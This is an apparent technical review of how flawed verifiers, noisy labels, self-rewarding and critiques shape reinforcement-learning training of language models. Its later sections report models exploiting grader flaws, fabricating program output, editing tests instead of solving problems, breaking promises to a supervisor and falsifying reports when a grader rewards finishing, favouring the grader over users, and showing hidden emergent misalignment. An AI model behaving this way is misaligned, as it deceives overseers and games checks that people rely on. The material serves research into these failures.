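√(min(K, log M))

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the base policy and M is the number of comparisons. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer wastes some of the data. If it is much larger, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so the safe distance grows very slowly. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by about a tenth.

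To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on them, and recorded the highest true reward each could reach. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the safe distance in reinforcement learning may differ.

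Their labels also came from the true reward, with at most some random noise, so more comparisons brought the proxy closer to the true reward. More comparisons would not shrink the reward gap of 0.49 in the worked example, because the raters share the bias that causes it.

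## Why systematic errors do more harm than random ones

A verifier that misjudges one response in five can still train a good policy if its errors are random. Such errors weaken the reward for being right, but they don't add a reward for anything else.

### How random errors weaken the reward

Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 20% of bad responses and wrongly fails 20% of good ones. A good response then passes 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so being good is worth 0.6 in expected reward. With a perfect verifier it would be worth 1. In general, the difference is

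J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the effect of J on GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In the model, the expected advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but it needs more steps, roughly twice as many at J = 0.5. If J is zero, accuracy drifts in no particular direction. If J is below zero, bad responses get higher rewards on average than good ones, and the policy gets worse.

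To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped unit test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

| J | Bad responses passed | Good responses failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
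| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fall in the predicted order, but training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. This may be partly because GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, when it computes advantages. When most responses are bad, passing 70% of them makes the rewards vary far more than failing 70% of the few good ones does, and a larger σ shrinks the advantages.

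When training includes a KL penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning. In the exact solution from the previous section, training multiplies the odds of a good response by e^(J/β). If 30% of the base policy's responses are good and β is 0.25, a perfect verifier (J = 1) raises that share to 96%, while a verifier with J = 0.6 raises it only to 83%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for repeated GRPO updates in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. This is consistent with the work of Rad and colleagues, who trained without the penalty but whose equations also give a lower final accuracy when it is included. Gupta and Joshi put the losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments at between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Some of that loss may come from the training setup, which lacked the usual limit on the size of each update.

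### How much random noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the reward of every response, so J was only 0.2. The model's score on the standard MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions.

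Llama 3.1 8B tolerated much less noise. Its accuracy fell to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. The Qwen model may have needed little information from the verifier. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to", Qwen still peaked at 70.2%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that models tolerate noisy rewards best on tasks that already suit them. Training seems to have brought out an ability that Qwen had and Llama lacked, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how much noise a model can tolerate while learning something new.

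Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in code generation. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. Late in training, the model's scores were within one percentage point of those from a run with no reversals when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points at 30%. They dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so it has the correct sign as long as p is below a half.

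Errors in single responses did more damage than errors in whole groups. Reversing 10% of responses individually lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in single responses to have little effect on final performance. The gap may come from GRPO's normalisation, because one wrongly passed response in a group of failures gets a very large advantage. The 0.864 is based on only two runs.

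### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

All these experiments introduced errors at random, so the verifier's error rates stayed the same throughout training. The rate of a systematic error can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these perfectly, so the researchers could introduce one error at a time and still measure true accuracy.

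The experiments used two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, each trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four responses to each. In some runs, the verifier made random errors. In others, it failed correct answers that had a certain format, passed wrong answers that were close enough to the correct one, or passed any response that contained a chosen word.

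The researchers sort the results into four outcomes. In the *ideal* case, true accuracy rises as it does with a perfect verifier. In the *delayed* case, it rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls well below that level, and in a *collapse*, it eventually falls. The table shows the percentage of new problems each trained model solved on a single try.

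| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Fails correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
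| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%. "Delayed" understates the harm to OLMo, whose 80.0% is well short of 93.5%. Even so, randomly passing half of all wrong answers did far less harm than passing the ones that contained a particular word.

A systematic false negative mostly delays learning because the policy can avoid it and still answer correctly. If the verifier fails answers in one format, correct answers in another format still pass, and training reinforces those, so the false negative rate falls by itself. In an extreme version, the verifier failed every response in English, so almost nothing passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then got better at arithmetic. But the policy can't always avoid the error. If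 a verifier fails every answer to some type of question, the policy can't learn from those questions.

A systematic false positive instead teaches the policy to produce the responses that are wrongly rewarded. At the start, about one response in five is correct, so an ordinary response gets an average reward of about 0.2, while one with the trigger word always gets 1. Training therefore makes the trigger word more common until nearly every response contains it. The responses in a group then all get the same reward, so learning stops.

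The damage depends on which word the verifier rewards, because training reinforces the whole way of answering that tends to contain that word. Models trained with the "Certainly" error began their responses with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as before, so they kept the skill they had gained before learning stopped. Models trained with the "python" error wrote a short program and then made up its output, because they couldn't run it. One gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

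Measuring J only at the start doesn't help predict this. If 1% of wrong responses contain the trigger at first and the verifier makes no other mistakes, J is 0.99, which suggests that training will be nearly perfect, but J falls to zero once every response contains the trigger.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether the responses with a trigger tend to be good ones. For each response, they calculate the advantage A* that a perfect verifier would have given it. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger t is

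C(t) = the average of A* over the responses that contain t

If half the responses in every group are correct, a correct response has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. A trigger's conditional advantage, C(t), is then +0.5 if 75% of the responses with that trigger are correct, and −0.5 if 25% are. Because advantages average zero over all responses, multiplying C(t) by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between the trigger and the true advantage. As in the previous section, the sign of this covariance shows whether accurate rewards would make the trigger more common.

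To test the measure, they chose about 60 three-token phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained one model with each phrase as the trigger. These four runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
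| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau. They belong to correct solutions, so even a rare one spreads as the model learns to solve the problems. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage, which usually appear in bad responses, led to collapse if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt without answering. Rarer phrases of this kind, including the least harmful of the four triggers, tended to disappear, presumably because the policy learned correct arithmetic before it had sampled them often enough.

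The same error can affect starting models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger produces a pass. When "python" produced a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit it. An unreliable trigger probably stops being an advantage once ordinary responses are correct more often than the trigger produces a pass.

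The basic pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the experiments used planted errors in simple arithmetic, mostly with small models. Real verifiers can have several faults at once, and their mistakes may depend on the question as well as the response.

### A lower error rate that did more harm

The close-enough verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, whether too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept near misses on one side only. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed and so lowered the initial false positive rate, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo.

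The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. With a two-sided tolerance, the right answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so it is the safest target. With a one-sided tolerance, the right answer is at the edge of the range, and a small mistake in the wrong direction fails. A policy that makes small mistakes can therefore pass more often by aiming away from the right answer.

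### Alternating with a perfect verifier

A developer might be able to use a much better verifier for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step and the flawed one on the rest. Errors that had made accuracy plateau then mostly just delayed training. With the "python" error, accuracy still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented the collapse.

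In most cases the policy still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed verifier then passed every answer and gave no training signal, so the policy learned only on the steps with the perfect verifier. The benefit of alternating between the verifiers may therefore disappear if the developer later uses only the flawed one, although the study didn't test this.

### Wrong answers the model already believes

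The policy can't cause a wrong label in an answer key, but it can learn from one if it is able to produce the wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label *active*. If the policy never produces that answer, the label is *inactive*, and the question is wasted because every response fails.

Wrong labels affect training most when they are the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a public set of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had trained on this set and concluded that wrong labels did little harm. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right or had unreliable labels. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining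 12,769.

On each of these questions the verifier marks every correct answer wrong, so the false negative rate is 100% and J equals minus the false positive rate. J is therefore negative whenever the policy repeats its old mistake. The trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of benchmarks than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Anyone watching only the reward, however, would have thought the run was going well, because the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. The model was being rewarded for answers it already tended to give.

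Smaller amounts of this error also did harm. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. At 50%, five modified training algorithms, including one that corrects the rewards using the known error rates, did little better than plain GRPO. This correction assumes random errors, but these errors depend on the question.

The loss is still much smaller than in the "python" collapse. Each wrong label rewards a different answer, so the policy may have no single bad habit to carry over to new questions. Learning from correctly labelled questions can also carry over to mislabelled ones. When Yang and colleagues gave half the questions wrong labels, the model's accuracy at first rose equally on both halves, and only later fell behind on the mislabelled half. The outcome also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models still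 improved on new problems after training on their own most frequent wrong answers, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalised poorly.

Labels that the model rarely produces can also do damage. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as the answer key, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. Most such labels should have no effect, since no response matches them. But GRPO gives a large advantage to a response that is the only one in its group to match the label, so the few rewards that do occur may strongly reinforce guessing.

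Zhu and Kang also studied naturally occurring errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that human annotators had made mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

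## How a bias grows over training rounds and spreads to new contexts

An error planted in an arithmetic experiment affects one model on one kind of task. A commercial chatbot goes through many kinds of training, and its outputs often help train its successor. An error in one reward can therefore affect prompts and models that the reward was never used on.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and, at a safety researcher's request, included the words "goblin" and "gremlin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. GPT-4o's flattery had become obvious within days, but a few goblins in metaphors didn't seem alarming. These metaphors became much more common with GPT-5.4,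 and OpenAI looked for the cause.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which instructed the model to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

The instruction explains part of this, but OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher, which should make the words more common during training.

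OpenAI doesn't give the size of the gap or show that the words themselves raised the score. Responses with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. The words could have spread in either case, just as the habit of following hints spread in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where the reward depended only on correctness.

### Transfer to prompts without the reward

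OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. If the word "goblin" appeared 50 times per 1,000 responses with the instructions and once per 1,000 without, doubling both rates would give 100 and two. The increase without the instructions is much harder to notice, but it affects far more users.

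The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective doesn't predict any such transfer, because it reweights the responses to each prompt separately. Soubki and colleagues trained a toy policy that works this way, with a separate parameter for each of the 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts, so an update on one prompt leaves the others unchanged. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. The equal proportional increase looks as if training had added a fixed amount to the word's log-probability regardless of the prompt, though OpenAI doesn't report what changed inside the model.

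Developers may also be able to use transfer to spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are studying whether rewarding traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations improves a model's behaviour in areas outside its training.

### Reuse of a model's outputs

The second route is the reuse of an earlier model's responses as training data. A new model trained on responses that mention goblins can pick up the habit of mentioning them without receiving the reward that produced it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

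Reusing a model's responses as training data can make a habit grow. Suppose one response in 1,000 has the habit, and each new model exactly reproduces the share in its fine-tuning data. If developers select that data without regard to the habit, the share stays at 0.1%. If they are 1.5 times as likely to keep a response with the habit as one without it, the odds of the habit grow by half each round. The share reaches about 0.8% after five rounds and 5.5% after ten.

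GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Reused outputs probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from the effects of other parts of the training.

The two routes need different remedies, because removing a reward stops it from reinforcing the habit but leaves the existing examples in the data. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was too far along to benefit fully from these changes, so OpenAI also added an instruction telling Codex to avoid mentioning goblins, and published a command that lets users remove it.

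Filtering works better for some traits than others. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had after fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Replacing the responses to some small sets of prompts with responses from a different "teacher" model removed both traits, but dropping the same prompts from the data did not. The traits must therefore also have come from the original teacher's other responses, although Engels and Nanda don't know which features of those responses carried them.

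A filter should work better on the word "goblin" than on blackmail, because a search for the word finds every example that contains it. But the search would miss a playful response that mentions a different creature, and training on that response may still teach the model the style that led to the goblins.

### When a policy labels its own training data

In the goblin case, the reward still came from outside the policy. Some developers train on questions without known answers and have the policy supply the reward too. The policy answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. A "hard" version gives a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the rest, while a "soft" version sets each response's reward to the share of responses with the same answer. Other methods reward the policy for being confident, as measured by its own token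 probabilities.

Majority voting can improve a policy at first. Suppose on 60% of questions, 60% of the policy's responses give the right answer. On the other 40%, half the responses share one wrong answer and only 30% are right. The table shows what happens if training with the hard reward continues until all responses to each question agree. It assumes the groups are large and learning on one question doesn't affect another.

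| | Majority right | Majority wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Average reward before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy after | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Average reward after | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, then stops. On the questions where the majority answer is wrong, reward doubles while accuracy falls to zero. A developer who sees only the reward can't tell these questions from the others. Once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero, so further training with the same reward can't correct the mistake.

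In a real model, learning does carry over between questions, so the final accuracy could be higher or lower. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measured what happens with two main quantities:

reward noise = average of |r − r*|

self-feedback bias = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

Here r is the reward used in training, r* is the reward a perfect verifier would give, and r̃ is the reward the policy's responses would earn under its own voting rule. Self-feedback bias is 1 when the policy alone determines the reward, as in ordinary majority voting.

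With the hard reward, the noise is zero when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, the noise equals the share of responses that give the majority answer plus the share that are right, or 0.8 in the example. If the wrong answer grows to 90% of responses and the right one shrinks to 5%, the noise rises to 0.95. So the labels get worse as the policy becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The soft reward spreads credit over several answers. In this example, that cuts the initial noise from 0.8 to 0.5 if the remaining 20% of responses agree with each other. But it also gives some credit to wrong answers when the majority is right.

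To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic, using correct rewards that they corrupted in controlled ways. As in the experiments with flawed verifiers, more noise slowed learning and could make training collapse, and for a given amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Tying the reward more closely to the policy's own answers helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

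The next experiments used actual self-rewarding methods on the same task. Noise accumulated during training, the errors shifted towards undeserved rewards, and accuracy stopped improving. Basing rewards on the policy's judgment of its own responses, instead of on vote counts, weakened the link between policy and reward overall, but the link could remain strong on wrong answers.

Their remedy is to have several policies vote together. All of them answer each question, and the training program averages their answer shares, so one policy's confident mistake has less influence. The reward for a response is

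r = (1 − α) · soft reward + α · hard reward

where α is the group's confidence in the most common answer. If the policies agree, the reward is close to a plain majority vote. If they disagree, it spreads credit more evenly, and the program also uses fewer of the responses that gave the most common answer. Each policy trains on a different part of the questions, which helps to keep the policies different. At the end, the researchers merge them into one model, so using it costs no more than using a single policy.

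This method did 6.2% better than the best existing self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. But it depends on the policies making different mistakes. If most of them give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote, just as hiring more raters doesn't remove an error they all share. Labels from outside the loop, such as a verifier's, don't have this weakness.

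A policy that grades itself without any criteria can change in much stranger ways. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which was mostly a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own scores. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9, which became the reward. The prompts were mainly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. Zhong ran the training 60 times, with two versions of the request for a score. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

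The 60 models all ended up different. Some claimed to have feelings, one style resembled a party loyalist's, and another consisted of hyphenated nonsense. One model learned to announce that its draft was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong rewarded the scoring reply only for naming a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to give high scores. Answers that prompted high scores still became more common.

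Because sampling is random, a training run may produce one kind of answer early, reward it, and then produce more of it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in simulations. Even if two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, training can strengthen the policy's existing tendency to use one of them.

### Learning to aim at the grader

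A policy that mentions goblins has learned a particular habit that raises its reward. A policy might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly and producing it. Such a policy would adapt to a new grader's biases as soon as it learned about them, without further training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking*. It differs from *reward hacking*, which means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is awarded. A model can hack a reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

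It's hard to identify reward-seeking from ordinary behaviour, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader do the same thing when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

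grader gap = (use of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (use of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to state both sets of preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might act as if users shared them.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They also tested conflicts involving OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often on matters of style. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change.

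The same method worked on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

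| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint expects the grader to reward honesty, it looks more honest than the early one, so a developer who tested it only in those situations would get a misleading result. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference in a second test, which involved falsifying a report.

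Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured whether these models would follow the grader's preference between two harmless ways of building a list in Python. The average grader gap was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that trick.

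To check the measure, the researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing version slightly favoring the grader. The original model already favored the grader, and the training to please users may not have been strong enough to reverse that.

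The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run of one model, o3. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and didn't find it. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could come from poorly chosen documents. The result is still a reason not to assume that every training run has the same effect as o3's.

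### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A developer who trains on a wider range of tasks to remove narrow habits could make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this based on a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very rare start if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be.

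When the amount of training is fixed, adding more kinds of task leaves fewer updates that can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates, divided evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, training can reinforce the trick in about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 kinds, it can do so in about ten. A strategy that works on every task can be reinforced in all 10,000 updates in both cases. Researchers could test this argument with the framework from Apollo Research, which is designed to measure such training pressures.

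The general strategy could also be an honest attempt to do what each task asks. If the graders are accurate, this strategy earns the same reward as reward-seeking, so training doesn't favour either. A biased grader gives reward-seeking an advantage, because the honest strategy loses reward whenever the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues argue that if a model is already reward-seeking, safety training that penalises bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader penalises.

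### From reward hacking to broader misbehaviour

A learned exploit can also affect behaviour largely unrelated to the exploited task. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, among others, in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in the training. They attribute this to the models treating the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for the wider pattern in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that the training never included.

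Developers can limit the spread by changing the prompt during training. With *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model to do the unwanted thing, for example to pass the tests by any trick available, and then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Rewarding the model for cheating then also rewards it for following instructions, which reduces the conflict between what the developer asks for and what the grader rewards. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the broader misbehaviour.

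OpenAI rewarded goblin references only under the Nerdy prompt, yet they spread anyway, which seems to be evidence against this approach. The difference may be that the Nerdy prompt called for playfulness but not for goblins, whereas an inoculation prompt calls for the exact behaviour that earns the reward. Training would then be less likely to turn that behaviour into a general habit.

Even when the method seems to work, the misbehaviour may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain trigger. A developer who uses a special prompt in training should therefore test the finished model on prompts with similar wording as well as on ordinary ones.

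## Written critiques and feedback that withholds the answer

Unlike a reward of 0, a written critique can show which step of an answer went wrong. But it can also introduce errors that a number can't. It may point to the wrong step, or it may reveal the answer, so that the policy learns to rely on help it won't have once deployed.

Suppose a policy asked for 17 × 24 writes, "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the answer is 398." One reviewer replies, "The correct answer is 408." Another replies, "17 × 4 isn't 58. Work out that product again." After reading the first critique, the policy can write 408 without multiplying anything. It may write "340 + 58 = 408", which passes a verifier that checks only the final answer. If it reads the second critique instead, it still has to find 68 and redo the sum. The second critique is *answer-free feedback*, because it locates the error without stating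 the correct result.

### Three routes into the policy

The simplest way to use a critique is to train on revised answers. The policy rewrites its attempt after reading the critique, and the developer then fine-tunes the policy to produce the revision directly from the question.

A developer can also put the critique in the prompt during reinforcement learning. The policy makes new attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the update makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. After deployment, prompts don't include a critique, so the improvement has to carry over to prompts without one.

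*Self-distillation* needs no revised answer. The policy attempts the question alone. A second copy of the same model then receives the question, some extra information and the attempt, and calculates how probable each token would have been given that information. This informed copy writes nothing. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's by minimising the average, over all positions t in the attempt, of

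D(π_copy(· | x, c, y_<t), π(· | x, y_<t))

Here c is the extra information, y_<t is the attempt up to position t, and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as KL divergence. If c is the critique of "58", the copy should give "58" a low probability and "68" a high one. GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the failed attempt equally, including the correct "340".

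### When the critique is wrong

Now suppose the reviewer wrongly marks 17 × 20 = 340 as an error. If the developer trains on revised answers, the policy may replace 340 with a wrong number, and fine-tuning then teaches that number unless a verifier removes the revision. If the critique is in the prompt, attempts that follow it usually fail a verifier and get no reward, but a judge with the same misconception would reward them. In self-distillation, the copy of the policy that sees the critique may lower the probability of "340", and the policy learns to do the same without any check on whether the change improves the answer.

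Models follow incorrect critiques. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave trained policies a critique and one chance to revise, without further training. In one condition, the critic worked from reversed verdicts, treating right answers as wrong and wrong ones as right. A Qwen3-4B policy trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 61.2% on eight mathematics and science benchmarks without a critique, 64.8% with an accurate one and 58.7% with a reversed one. On TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, reversed critiques lowered its score from 49.9% to 39.8%.

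Training with critiques didn't make the policy less susceptible to wrong verdicts. When the verdicts were reversed, the score of a version trained with critiques in its prompt (Critique-GRPO) fell from 63.7% to 60.9%, a slightly larger drop than the GRPO policy's.

### How the answer leaks

Even a perfectly accurate critique can do harm if it contains the answer. In self-distillation, the extra information is often a complete solution. The prompt that *DAPD* (2026) uses for the informed copy includes one, together with instructions not to copy or paraphrase it and to derive the same final answer by independent reasoning. But the copy only scores the policy's tokens, and the solution still affects those scores. In the multiplication example, this could happen as follows:

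1. The policy attempts the question without the solution. After it writes "17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408", it has a 20% chance of writing "Wait" and checking its work.
2. The informed copy has 408 in its prompt, so a check is unnecessary. It gives "Wait" a probability of 2%.
3. The log of the ratio between these probabilities, log(0.02/0.20), is about −2.3, so training makes "Wait" less likely.
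4. In use, the policy has no solution. When it miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58, it is now less likely to check.

This is *answer leakage*, in which solution information in the feedback shapes a policy that won't have that information when it is used. The policy has learned to respond as confidently as a model that was given the answer, but it lacks the information that justified that confidence.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found this pattern in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They scored the same attempts with two versions of a large model, one with the solution in its prompt and one without. The version with the solution penalised words such as "but" and "maybe", even in an attempt that reached the right answer, while the version without it generally favoured them. A smaller model trained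 on scores from the version with the solution wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.9 before training and 3.8 after training on the other version's scores.

They then trained five reasoning models by self-distillation with full solutions and tested them on three mathematics competitions. The scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
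|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo 7B Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The losses appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With that many tokens, the original models could explore and correct themselves, while the trained models tended to stop early. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the original models or better, because they reached an answer sooner.

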